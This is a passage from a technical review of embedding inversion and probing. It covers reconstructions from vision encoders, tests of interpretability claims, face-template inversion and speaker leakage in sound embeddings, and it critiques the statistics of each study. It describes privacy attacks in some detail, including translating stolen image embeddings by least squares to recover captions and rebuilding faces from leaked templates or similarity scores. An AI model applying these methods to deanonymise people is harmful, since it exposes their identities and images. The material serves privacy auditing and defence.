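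MAE's low rFID suggests that encoders keep more detail when their training rewards it. Allakhverdov and colleagues tested this on SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images to texts. SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, match its own outputs for different views of an image, and predict masked parts.

The comparison used the reconstruction method described earlier, with 115,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset for training and another 4,000 for validation. The researchers tested both encoders at four resolutions, from 224 to 512 pixels a side. They scored each reconstruction by comparing its CLIP or SigLIP2 embedding with that of the original image. SigLIP2's reconstructions were closer to the originals at every resolution, with either scoring model. The researchers attribute the difference to the training objective, and conclude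 that training on image-based tasks preserves more information than training to match images with texts.

That explanation is plausible, but the two encoders also differ in their training data. Both learned from WebLI, a collection of images and texts from the web, but SigLIP used only the English part while SigLIP2 used many languages. SigLIP2 also added all three extra tasks at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

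The scoring raises further doubts. SigLIP2 was both one of the encoders being compared and one of the two models used for scoring, although the result held when CLIP was used instead. Neither scoring model measures fine detail directly. The $p$-values, as low as $10^{-123}$, show that the two encoders differ reliably but give little indication of how much. The method also ignores the lengths of the vectors, so it would underestimate SigLIP if SigLIP stores more of its detail in those lengths than SigLIP2 does.

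Higher resolution also improved the reconstructions. The number of values per pixel was the same at every resolution, so a likely reason is that each vector described a smaller part of the scene. However, the judges shrink every picture to 224 or 256 pixels a side before scoring it, which hides small errors in the larger reconstructions. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* reports the same patterns for training objective and resolution across CLIP, SigLIP, InternViT and the segmentation encoder SAM. It covers additional encoders but uses the same method, so it is not an independent check.

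### What a single vector reveals

All of these reconstructions start from token grids. A pooled embedding has far fewer numbers, and its owner may care less about pixels than about whether a stranger could learn what the picture shows. In *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover what an image shows from its pooled embedding without reconstructing its pixels. They attacked embeddings from Google's Gemini, Cohere, Nomic and CLIP, assuming that the attacker could not inspect the encoders.

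The attacker first needs some images together with their stolen embeddings, and computes embeddings of the same images with an encoder of their own. Let the rows of $E_V$ be the stolen embeddings and those of $E_A$ the attacker's. The attacker finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert E_A-E_VW\rVert^2,$$

and can then translate any other stolen embedding into their own embedding space. There, a trained search model finds the closest tags, which are short phrases such as "man rides horse" or "red car". A language model turns the tags into a caption.

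The search rarely found the exact tags, and scores for exact matches stayed below 0.25 even with 10,000 image pairs for computing $W$. Scores reached 0.8 when Chen and colleagues also accepted any of the 50 tags closest in meaning to a correct one. However, the correct tags for that score are the ones the attacker's own encoder would have found for the same image, so it measures how well the translation worked. Scores against tags from human captions were substantially lower.

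Chen and colleagues compared the generated captions with captions that a language model had written from the true tags. They scored the match with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, on a scale up to 100. The attack scored nearly 50 with 10,000 pairs and still scored above 20 with a single pair. The researchers conclude that leaking even one data point makes embeddings vulnerable.

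The mathematics doesn't support that conclusion. If the only known pair consists of a stolen embedding $v$ and the attacker's embedding $a$, the least-squares solution is $W=v^\top a/\lVert v\rVert^2$. Any other stolen embedding $u$ then becomes

$$uW=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,a,$$

which is always a multiple of $a$. After the embeddings are scaled to length one, every image has the same translated embedding, apart from a possible change of sign. The attacker would get essentially the same tags for every picture. The score of 20 is best read as an accidental null control, showing what a generic caption earns on this test. The rise from about 20 to nearly 50 is the real evidence of leakage, and it is substantial.

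The attack recovered the general scene more easily than the relations between objects. Chen and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate rough pictures from the translated embeddings, then asked vision-language models to describe the scene from those pictures, the tags or the captions. The descriptions agreed well with the same models' descriptions of the original images, scoring about 0.75 to 0.88 for the type of scene. For relations between objects, some models scored between 0 and 10%. If a pooled embedding of a holiday photograph leaked, a stranger could therefore probably learn that the photograph shows people on a beach. These experiments don't test whether the stranger could also read a sign or recognise a face.

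### What connectors change

In a vision-language model, the connector converts the encoder's vectors for the language model, and some connectors also reduce the number of vectors. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how three connectors change these vectors.

| Model | Encoder's output | Connector's output | Change in the total count of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 vectors of 1,024 | 576 vectors of 4,096 | four times as many |
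| Idefics2 | 576 vectors of 1,152 | 64 vectors of 4,096 | 60% fewer |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 vectors of 1,280 | 144 vectors of 3,584 | 30% fewer |

Their first measure finds the images most similar to each image before and after the connector, and counts how many appear in both lists. The overlap was around half for LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL.

A low overlap doesn't prove that information has been lost. Multiplying one coordinate of every vector by 100 would reorder the neighbours completely, but dividing it by 100 would restore the original order. Li and colleagues used each photograph in a bird collection to search for others of the same species. The top five results included a correct match for 11.7% of the photographs with the output of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder and 26.4% with the output of its connector, so the reordering had made the species easier to find. For LLaVA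 and Idefics2, the connector made the search worse.

The second measure is a form of inversion that reconstructs the embedding instead of the image. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the encoder's vectors from the connector's output and measured the squared error, after rescaling the vectors by their mean and standard deviation. On COCO photographs the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL.

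If these figures are averages per number, as their size suggests, a network that always predicted the mean would score about 1. On that reading, more than 90% of the variation in the encoder's output can be recovered from the output of LLaVA's connector, even though the connector reorders many of the neighbours. The result for Qwen2.5-VL is no better than always predicting the mean. The reconstruction network probably failed to learn in that case, since a connector whose output is so useful for finding birds is unlikely to retain nothing of the encoder's vectors.

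Differences between the reconstruction networks also make the three models hard to compare. Li and colleagues used a simple three-layer network for LLaVA and large transformers for the other two. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA with the same connector, the error on three other datasets rose from about 0.05 to between 0.23 and 0.24. They acknowledge that they can't separate the connector's losses from the limits of the reconstruction network. They also acknowledge that their attempts to reconstruct pixels were inconclusive.

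Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. Li and colleagues sorted the COCO photographs by reconstruction error and scored each model's captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. Idefics2's captions scored 66.1 on the quarter of photographs with the lowest error and 40.8 on the quarter with the highest. LLaVA showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and Qwen2.5-VL showed almost none. Cluttered photographs may be harder both to reconstruct and to describe, which would produce the same pattern even if the connector were not the cause.

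A test on questions from blind and partially sighted people is more specific, because the dataset marks where the answer appears in each photograph. LLaVA was less accurate when the reconstruction error was high in the marked part, but slightly more accurate when it was high elsewhere, which general clutter would not easily explain. In one example, a user asked for the fifth number in a picture, and LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8". Patches showing that number were among the ten with the highest error. A high error shows where the reconstruction network struggled, but it doesn't establish that the language model couldn't read the digit, since others have recovered whole codes from the visual tokens of such systems.

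### Traces that a reconstruction would not show

Even the most accurate reconstruction from DINOv3-L is off by about nine levels per pixel value. Light JPEG compression usually changes a photograph by less than that, so the reconstruction's error would hide the compression marks. Yet Ramos and colleagues could read such marks from many encoders with simple probes, as described earlier.

The traces depend strongly on how an encoder was trained. Encoders trained on images and texts, such as CLIP and SigLIP, generally revealed the most about how an image had been processed, and some supervised classifiers came close. Self-supervised encoders generally revealed the least. Ramos and colleagues suggest that strong alterations to the training images explain the difference. Self-supervised training often penalises an encoder for recording such alterations, as SimCLR's does, whereas CLIP's training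 makes little use of them.

The camera also affects which images an encoder represents as similar. Ramos and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr and checked whether each one's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or conventional). For a large CLIP model, 70.0% did, compared with 54.1% for DINOv2. People photograph different subjects with phones, which may account for part of both figures.

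These traces can change what a system recognises. In another experiment, Ramos and colleagues classified each test photograph by its nearest neighbours among labelled photographs, and controlled which of those had been processed in the same way as the test photograph. Shared processing could improve classification when the matching photographs belonged to the correct class, and cause errors when they belonged to another. An encoder can therefore retain a detail that affects classification even though nobody would see it in a reconstruction.

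Reconstruction quality would also be a poor predictor of how strongly an encoder retains these traces. DINOv2 and SigLIP2 had almost the same rFID in Zheng and colleagues' test, but they belong to the two groups of encoders that differed most in how much they revealed about an image's processing.

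## Testing interpretability claims by inversion

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network represents and how it reaches its outputs. Most of their claims are of four kinds, and inversion can help assess each in a different way.

| Claim | What inversion can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder discards A | Refute the claim by recovering A under proper controls | Whether A is absent when recovery fails |
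| The encoder is invariant to B | Refute the claim with reconstructions that follow changes in B | Whether B still affects the embedding when the reconstructions don't change |
| This direction in the embedding stands for C | Show whether editing the direction changes C in the decoded picture | Whether the rest of the system reads the direction in the same way |
| This explanation reports what the model computed | Show whether the input alone, rebuilt from the model's internal activations, would support the same explanation | Whether the explanation describes a cause of the output |

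### Discarded details and ignored changes

Invariance differs from discarding in that it concerns pairs of inputs rather than what one embedding holds. An encoder is invariant to lighting if changing the lighting leaves the embedding the same. Testing for invariance therefore requires two versions of one photograph, as in Dosovitskiy and Brox's experiment with recoloured apples. Comparing the two embeddings directly is simpler but gives only a distance. Decoding both embeddings can show whether the difference concerns the lighting.

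A classifier can recognise a bird against any background and still retain information about the background, though people often infer from its outputs that it has filtered this information out. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, tested whether this filtering happens. He blended faint textures into the backgrounds of 1,024 bird photographs, leaving the birds unchanged, and divided the channels of a layer into four separate blocks. He then compared each block's response to the edit with the response of all the other channels. In a ResNet-18 classifier, the cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.56 to 0.60 higher, depending on the block, for the same photograph than for different photographs with the same texture. Information about the background was therefore still present, and spread widely across the layer. Inversion had suggested this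 idea to Shu, but his test didn't use inversion.

### Swapping colours inside the embedding

Allakhverdov and colleagues used inversion to test a claim of the third kind, about how SigLIP2 represents colour. They had already trained a decoder to rebuild photographs from SigLIP2's token grid. They then asked whether applying one fixed matrix $Q$ to every vector in the grid could have the same effect as swapping the photograph's red and blue channels.

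They required $Q$ to be orthogonal, $Q^\top Q=I$, so that it preserves lengths and angles. They also required $QQ=I$, because swapping the channels twice restores the photograph. To fit the matrix, they took 1,024 photographs, made a colour-swapped copy of each, and encoded both versions. Every position in the grid then supplied a pair of vectors, $f_j$ from the original and $f_j^*$ from the copy. They looked for the orthogonal matrix that minimises

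$$\sum_j\lVert Qf_j-f_j^*\rVert^2.$$

The exact solution to this problem is $Q=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $\sum_j f_j^*f_j^\top$. A final adjustment made $Q$ its own inverse.

The researchers then applied $Q$ to the embeddings of new photographs and decoded the results. The decoded pictures had red and blue swapped, and looked almost identical to reconstructions from photographs in which the researchers had swapped the two colors in the pixels before encoding.

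A matrix with these properties leaves some directions unchanged and reverses the others. Swapping red and blue does the same to pixels, since it preserves green and the sum of red and blue but reverses the sign of red minus blue. The whole set of directions that $Q$ reverses is therefore a candidate for where SigLIP2 stores the difference between red and blue.

The researchers also fitted a matrix without either constraint. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales vectors that stay on the same line, still clustered near $+1$ and $-1$. This pattern is evidence about the encoder, because the fit neither forced it nor involved the decoder.

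The decoder's prior probably doesn't explain the swapped colours, since it favours natural ones. The decoder also couldn't have learned the swap, because Allakhverdov and colleagues trained it on ordinary embeddings and fitted $Q$ on different photographs using only the encoder's output. They add that the decoder's usual errors are small and local, whereas the swap changes the whole picture. The experiment is good evidence that SigLIP2 retains colour, and that one linear map captures much of what a colour swap does to its embeddings.

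A decoder artefact could still make $Q$ look more accurate than it is. The decoder probably ignores some directions in the embedding, and $Q$ could distort those without any visible effect. Two matching pictures would then come from quite different embeddings. Edited vectors may also fall outside the range on which the decoder trained, and the researchers acknowledge that its behaviour there is an open question. They judged the swap from example pictures and eigenvalues. A direct check needs no decoder. For a held-out photograph $x$ and its swapped copy $x^*$, one can compute

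$$\frac{\lVert Qf(x)-f(x^*)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)-f(x^*)\rVert}.$$

A value near 0 would mean that $Q$ reproduces the effect of the swap, and a value of 1 would mean that $Q$ gets no closer to that effect than leaving the embedding unchanged.

Two further experiments used matrices without the orthogonality constraint. One matrix, fitted to photographs with slightly weakened blue, removed more blue each time the researchers applied it, up to twelve times. This is useful evidence because the fit included only a single weakening. The other matrix mapped embeddings of greyscale photographs to those of their colour versions. It gave plausible colours to skin, grass and sky, but the decoder's prior also favours such colours. Earlier decoders had coloured grass green from greyscale features without any such matrix. Measuring the matrix's contribution would also require decoding the unedited greyscale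 embeddings.

### Explanations of activations in words

Some methods use one language model, the verbaliser, to describe the activations of another, the target, in words. The verbaliser receives the target's activations and answers questions about them. Correct answers may not show what the target knows, because the verbaliser might only be recovering the text that the target was processing and answering from its own knowledge.

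Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) used inversion to test this explanation for two methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first released in September 2025. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. The questions were about facts related to something in the target's input, such as the currency of a country.

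For the inversion baseline, they trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from Llama 3.1 8B's layer 15 activations. They then gave an ordinary copy of Llama the rebuilt text and the question, but no activations. The table compares this copy's accuracy with LIT's on the same layer.

| Question | LIT, from activations | Llama, from rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.78 | 0.82 |
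| Country a food comes from | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.42 | 0.42 |

On average, LIT and the rebuilt text scored about equally well (0.61 and 0.64). Li and colleagues write that inversion always scored higher when both methods used the same layer, but LIT scored higher on both questions about athletes. The results show that a good score on these questions is no evidence that a verbaliser does more than rebuild the text, though they don't prove that LIT works this way.

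The researchers then tested for knowledge that only the target had. They trained the target on biographies of invented people and asked the verbaliser about them. With entirely fictional names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the facts. When they instead used realistic names with shuffled attributes, the verbaliser's answers fitted the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

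They also reversed the roles, so that the verbaliser knew the fictional people and the target didn't. Accuracy was between 12% and 50%, although a faithful description of the target should have contained none of these facts. Guessing may explain part of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes was allowed many attempts per question.

In a natural language autoencoder, a verbaliser writes a short paragraph about an activation $h$, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the paragraph back into a vector $\hat h$. Training the two together to reduce $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ rewards paragraphs that preserve the information in the activation. The objection still applies to this built-in inversion test. Because the input text determines the activation, a paragraph that merely restated the text could also allow a good reconstruction.

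Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, answered the objection by holding the text constant. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four language models, each to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave all three copies the same prompts, which asked for the secret and contained none of the words. On these prompts, the verbaliser named a copy's own word at 12 to 25% of positions, depending on the model, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

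A verbaliser that only recovered the text would have given the same descriptions for all three copies. The verbaliser's own knowledge can't explain the difference either, because its training used only the original models. The descriptions must therefore contain information about how fine-tuning changed the target.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different methods, and because any verbaliser has learned the word "moon", unlike the fictional attributes on which the earlier methods failed. Torrielli and colleagues' result also covers only whether the verbaliser names the secret word. A paragraph that names it correctly can still contain false claims about the target's reasoning, and naming the word doesn't show that the verbalised activation caused the target's hints.

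### Retained information that the output ignores

The same objection applies to every inversion result. A reconstruction shows what an embedding retains, whereas interpretability claims are usually about what the network uses. This difference can be decisive when explaining the system's behaviour, but it hardly matters for privacy, because an attacker can use a detail that the system ignores.

Some vision transformer classifiers carry one vector for each image patch and one summary vector, and the final classification uses only the summary. Shu set the patch vectors of such a network to zero, one at a time, for all 49 patches in 128 photographs. At the last layer, this never changed the output. A decoder might recover a sharp picture from those last-layer vectors, but that picture could not explain the label. At an earlier layer, removing the patches that Shu had ranked as most influential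 affected the classification more than removing random patches did.

In vision-language models, the evidence comes from probes. In Zhang's study of blurred images, described earlier, the probes were right far more often than the answers changed. This gap overstates the effect, because if half the images are blurred, a probe that guesses is right half the time, which produces a gap of 50 percentage points even if the answers never change. The gap narrowed on questions where the answers were more sensitive to the image, which is more persuasive evidence that the models could respond to visual changes but often did not.

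Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, traced the evidence for correct answers through the layers of three models. Probes could detect this evidence in the middle layers, but it had little influence on the output until the last layers. When the researchers swapped internal states between runs, only states from late layers shifted the answer. Many answers also stayed the same, and were still scored as correct, as the researchers increased the blur on the images step by step to the strongest setting.

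*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) found that probes could read every tested aspect of a diagram from a single vector in LLaVA-1.5's image encoder. This information remained readable inside the language model, but the model's answers about diagrams were often wrong.

The visual information a system retains still limits what it can do. According to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), models did better on perception tasks when probes could read more visual information from their language-model layers. In the same study, the original SigLIP encoder scored higher on all six probing tasks than the version fine-tuned inside one vision-language model. Some wrong answers may therefore come from a poorer embedding rather than from a failure to use it.

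Information can also reach the output and largely cancel there. A classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum of its last features, so a background that adds 3 through features with positive weights and subtracts 2 through the others changes the score by only 1. Shu measured this with the ratio

$$R=\frac{(a+b)^2}{a^2+b^2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of the two groups of features. Values below 1 mean that the groups oppose each other. In this example, $R=1/13\approx0.08$. For a pet classifier, the average over 444 photographs was 0.91 for changes to the background and 1.09 for changes to the animal. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and the background groups reinforced each other in about 40% of the photographs.

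### Source-grounded inversion

Shu's two 2026 papers use inversion to suggest hypotheses but rely on interventions for causal conclusions, changing the network's internal state and measuring the effect on its output. Unlike the methods described so far, his method, source-grounded inversion, uses the original input as well as the feature under study. It runs the network on that input, records how each layer would respond to small changes, and uses these local derivatives to carry the feature back to the pixels. Linear maps fitted beforehand correct the result at each stage.

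The pictures can look excellent, and on 16 photographs their average cosine similarity to the source was 0.939, compared with 0.035 for an ordinary search. But when Shu combined the features of photograph A with the derivatives from photograph B, the picture had a similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A. Most of its appearance came from the derivatives, so it can't show what the features alone retain.

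One of Shu's own examples makes the problem exact. Suppose a network outputs only the length of its input, $h(x)=\lVert x\rVert$. The output is a single number and says nothing about the arrangement of the pixels. The derivative of $h$ is $x/\lVert x\rVert$, so carrying any positive number $c$ back to the pixels gives

$$c\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

a perfect copy of the photograph apart from its overall scale. Shu points to the fact that a feature of zero gives a blank picture as evidence that the method doesn't simply copy the source. That control is too weak, because $c=0$ also gives a blank picture in this example.

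Shu also tested whether source-grounded inversion could predict which small pixel edits would change a classifier's decision. Its ranking of the edits was almost unrelated to their true effects, with a rank correlation of 0.014, compared with 0.994 for a method based on the classifier's gradients. The result applies only to his method, but a decoder that works from the embedding alone also has no access to the later layers, so its output can't show how those layers will use a detail.

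### Following a reconstruction with an intervention

Suppose a decoder recovers the colour of a car from the token grid of a vision-language model. To test whether the model uses that colour, an experimenter could photograph the same car in red and in blue, run the model on the red photo, and replace its token grid with the one from the blue photo. If the model then answers "blue", the token grid controls the answer. This doesn't show which part of the grid matters, since every number in it may have changed.

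The next step is a narrower edit that changes only the directions associated with colour. It could use a matrix like $Q$, fitted without the language model. The experimenter would apply this edit to the red car's grid and ask the same question, then ask about the car's make and position. Those last two answers should stay the same. A random edit of equal size would show how easily any disturbance changes the answer.

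*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a similar test for sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate features. Even a perfect match between a feature's direction and the right concept is only correlational evidence. The test therefore removes the feature where the concept is present and adds it where the concept is absent. For removal, it divides the drop in the intended concept by the average change in all other concepts. A high ratio means the effect is specific to the intended concept. The feature's sign also matters, because a feature and its exact opposite can match a concept equally well but have opposite effects when added.

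The choice of where to intervene also matters. In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced which visual tokens influenced the answers of vision-language models and found that many of the most influential ones lay outside the relevant part of the image. Editing only the patches where a reconstruction shows the car could therefore have no effect even if the model uses the car's colour, because other patches may carry it as well.

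The result can also depend on which output the experimenter measures. In a vision transformer, Shu selected groups of 384 units that seemed to counteract the influence of the background, and weakened their response to a background edit by 10%. On 264 new photographs, weakening one group increased the background's average effect on the choice between a coot and a brambling, but reduced its effect on the choice between a black swan and a ruffed grouse. A second group showed the opposite pattern. The changes were tiny, at most 0.0004 in the difference between two class scores, but their confidence intervals excluded zero. The same units can therefore suppress the background's influence on one decision and increase it on another, so a claim that a network uses a detail has to specify the decision.

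## Identity in face and voice embeddings

When a face-recognition system enrols someone, it stores an embedding of their face, called a template. Mainstream systems keep templates instead of photographs to protect users' privacy, as Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *GMoE-FTI*. This works only if nobody can turn a template back into a face, which was always doubtful for encoders trained to preserve identity. A leak also does lasting harm because people can't replace their face the way they can a stolen password.

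### Four ways to rebuild a face

*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a typical attack. The attacker has one leaked template and can run pictures through the encoder, but doesn't have the encoder's weights or training data. They collect public or synthetic faces, train a decoder on those faces and their embeddings, and apply it to the leaked template. They can then try the resulting face on the same recognition system or a different one.

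In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), George, Yeh and colleagues at Persona, an identity-verification company, compared four published methods of inverting face embeddings. Such companies use general-purpose encoders to find duplicate or manipulated images, often because privacy rules restrict their use of face recognition, so they need to know whether these encoders identify people anyway.

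Two of the methods search for a face. DiffMI uses a diffusion model trained on faces. It starts from generated faces whose embeddings are close to the target, then adjusts the noise that produced them to bring the embeddings closer. ALSUV searches the internal codes of StyleGAN2, another face generator. It runs several searches in parallel and averages codes from the later steps, so the result depends less on any one step.

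Vec2Face instead trains a generator to produce a face directly from an embedding. The last method, Bob, needs only the target face's similarity scores with 99 reference faces. If the rows of a matrix $A$ are the reference embeddings and $z$ is the target embedding, the scores are $s=Az$. Bob estimates $z$ as $A^{+}s$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, and a separate decoder generates the face. If $z$ has 512 dimensions, 99 scores can determine only part of it.

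A trained decoder normally works for only one encoder. Shen and colleagues list 16 earlier face inverters with this limitation, and propose one that handles templates from an unknown recogniser. They trained a separate network for each of five recognisers, and a classifier that weights the networks' outputs by how closely a template resembles those from each recogniser. They report an average gain of 40% in the share of reconstructions that passed verification on seven recognisers not used in training.

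That result is surprising because rotating every template in a database leaves all the similarities between them unchanged, so training doesn't fix which direction stands for which facial feature. Two recognisers of the same design can use completely different directions for the same features, and an inverter with no example pairs from one of them has no obvious way to learn its directions. However, operators shouldn't rely on this obstacle, because anyone who can query the recogniser can collect the pairs.

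### Judging success with a second recogniser

George and colleagues gave each reconstruction and the original photograph to a separate face recogniser, and counted a success if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings reached a threshold. They used a separate recogniser because a search can match the target embedding with patterns that aren't real facial features, and such patterns are less likely than real features to produce a match in a second network.

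Reconstructions were tested with two face recognisers, ArcFace and AdaFace, and the results were averaged. Reconstructions from dedicated face recognisers passed 67 to 100% of the time, depending on the inversion method. Those from general-purpose encoders (CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and the copy-detection model SSCD) passed at or near 0% of the time with DiffMI, and rarely with the other three methods.

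| Encoder | Bob | Vec2Face | ALSUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| DINOv2 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| DINOv3 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| SSCD | 9.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Even these low rates may overstate what the methods recovered. The researchers set each judge's threshold at its equal error rate, the point where it accepts different people as often as it rejects the same person. A security system would use a much stricter threshold. If two random people pass 5% of the time at the researchers' threshold, a decoder that ignored the embedding would also score about 5%. George and colleagues give no pass rate for random faces, so the table doesn't show that the methods recovered any identity information. Most of the rates also barely changed after the researchers removed directions associated with identity from the embeddings, as expected if the matches were due to chance.

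The high rates for face templates are an incomplete positive control. Bob used the same decoder for every encoder, although it came from an attack on ArcFace-style templates. For Vec2Face, the researchers used the published model on ArcFace and trained their own versions for the other encoders. A failure on CLIP could therefore reflect a poorly matched or poorly trained decoder. ArcFace may also have been used to judge reconstructions of its own templates, since the published rates average both judges. That could raise ArcFace's rates somewhat, but it hardly explains such a large gap.

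### Matching people without rebuilding a face

Someone with a stolen face embedding can identify the person without reconstructing the face, by running a photograph of a known person through the same encoder and comparing the two embeddings. George and colleagues tested this with a linear probe that maps each embedding to a shorter vector. Two embeddings count as a match if their shorter vectors are similar enough. They trained the probe on 320 people, set the similarity threshold on another 80 and tested the probe on 80 more, with 20 photographs of each person.

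Two rates describe such a test. The true-accept rate is the share of same-person pairs that the probe accepts, and the false-accept rate is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers both. The researchers aimed for a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, comparing one photograph with those of 10,000 strangers would produce one wrong match on average.

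The table gives the true-accept rates on subsets of two face collections, CelebA and VGGFace2. The ranges cover training with 1, 4 or 16 photographs per person.

| Encoder | CelebA-20 | VGGFace2-20 |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 93.7–94.0% | 70.7–80.1% |
| CLIP | 16.4–19.8% | 3.5–14.1% |
| SSCD | 6.6–9.8% | 1.2–4.5% |
| DINOv3 | 4.5–6.8% | 3.1–9.6% |
| DINOv2 | 4.5–5.7% | 1.5–5.0% |

George and colleagues describe the general-purpose encoders as showing minimal linear access to identity. That is fair relative to ArcFace, but the encoders do much better than chance. A probe that ignored the embeddings would accept true pairs as often as false ones, 0.01% of the time. On CelebA-20, CLIP's lowest acceptance rate for true pairs is about 1,600 times that, and DINOv2's is 450 times.

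However, the CelebA-20 test can't confirm a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000, because it has only about 6,400 pairs of different people. The expected number of false accepts at that rate is 0.64. A single one already gives a rate of 1 in 6,400. If the probe makes none, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,100 with 95% confidence, even assuming that the pairs are independent:

$$\frac{3}{6400}\approx0.00047.$$

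At that rate, CLIP's 16.4% would still be about 350 times chance. The test therefore shows that the embeddings contain information linking photographs of the same person, although the exact operating point remains uncertain. The researchers could have reduced this uncertainty by scoring more pairs, since the 1,600 test photographs can form about 1.26 million pairs of different people. Those pairs would still involve only 80 people, so they would reduce it less than the same number of independent pairs would.

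The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the table. In another analysis with nominally the same settings, the true-accept rate for CLIP on CelebA-20 was 7.3% instead of 19.8%. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the rate to 26.9%, but the same kind of network reached only 2.3% on VGGFace2-20.

Low average accuracy can hide a serious leak, because an encoder that fails on most pairs may still match a few people with near certainty. *VoxGuard* (2025), a study of speech privacy, reports that equal error rates alone hid strong leaks of this kind. Measuring the true-accept rate at a strict threshold reveals them.

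The CLIP probe may rely partly on hair, clothing or setting, rather than on the face alone. George and colleagues blurred either the face or an equal area of background in pairs of photographs. With face recognisers, blurring the face reduced the similarity more. With the general-purpose encoders, blurring the face and blurring the background had about the same effect. The probe is still a privacy problem because it can link someone's photographs, but it may not work on a picture taken years later.

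### What CLIP reconstructions reveal about a person

Reconstructions by Athanasiou and colleagues seem to support a different conclusion about CLIP. Their examples preserve age, expression, apparent gender, skin tone and the details of a room or street. Athanasiou and colleagues describe faces and individual identities as recognisable.

Their own measurements on CelebA support a more cautious claim. A face detector found a face in 70.2% of the reconstructions from unprotected CLIP embeddings, but the ArcFace similarity between those faces and the originals was only marginally above chance and well below any threshold for verification. They conclude that the decoder recovers "scene-level appearance, not recognizable identity", which agrees with the other study.

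A picture can show many of a person's attributes correctly and still show someone else. Suppose a reconstruction matches the person's gender, age band (out of eight), skin tone (out of four) and hair colour (out of four). If all the values are equally common and independent, these attributes provide $1+3+2+2=8$ bits and narrow the candidates to 1 in 256. A false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 13.3 bits, so the picture would look convincingly like the source without passing verification. A colleague who also recognises the office in the background might still identify the person.

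The two studies also inverted different representations. George and colleagues inverted a pooled CLIP embedding of 512 numbers. Athanasiou and colleagues gave their decoder the whole token grid from a larger CLIP model, 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or about 514 times as many numbers. A leaked search index is more likely to contain the pooled embedding, while a service that runs a vision-language model may receive the grid. The leaked index may therefore not expose everything visible in reconstructions from the grid.

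Most of the evidence for recovered attributes consists of example pictures. A decoder could draw a child because the embedding encodes a playground, so testing for these attributes requires a null control that swaps embeddings between similar scenes. The evidence on hair colour is firmer, because a linear probe on CLIP's features classified hair into four colours with 91.4% accuracy.

The grid may still hold identity even though the inversion failed to recover it, because the compression in Stable Diffusion, the generator used, can cause small errors that change whom a face resembles. Testing the same generator on embeddings known to hold identity, such as ArcFace templates, would show whether it can reproduce a particular person's face.

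### Speakers in sound embeddings

Sound embeddings raise the same question about voices. The music audit by Glytsos and McFee doesn't test this, because they removed the vocals. Chhaglani (2027), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, examined encoders that recognise everyday sounds such as alarms, coughs and breaking glass. A smart speaker can send embeddings from these encoders to a server instead of the recording, and users may assume that this hides who was talking.

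Chhaglani used probes rather than inversion, on 100 two-second speech clips from five people in Common Voice, a public collection of volunteer recordings. Chhaglani trained a linear classifier on one clip per person and tested it on identifying the speaker in other clips. A second classifier predicted gender. The scores are balanced accuracy, which gives every speaker or gender equal weight.

| Encoder | Speaker (chance 0.20) | Gender (chance 0.50) |
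|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| PANNs | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| AST | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| YAMNet | 0.43 | 0.73 |

As a second measure, Chhaglani compared each encoder's embeddings with those of ECAPA-TDNN, a dedicated speaker recogniser. CLAP's were again the most closely related and YAMNet's the least. This agreement supports ranking CLAP first and YAMNet last, though both measures used the same 100 clips. The difference between PANNs and AST is too small to interpret.

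The gender scores are hard to generalise because clips from the same person could appear in both training and test data. A classifier that recognises all five voices can get every gender right without learning anything about gender. In the speaker test, the classifier may partly recognise a microphone or a room, because Common Voice contributors record themselves on their own equipment.

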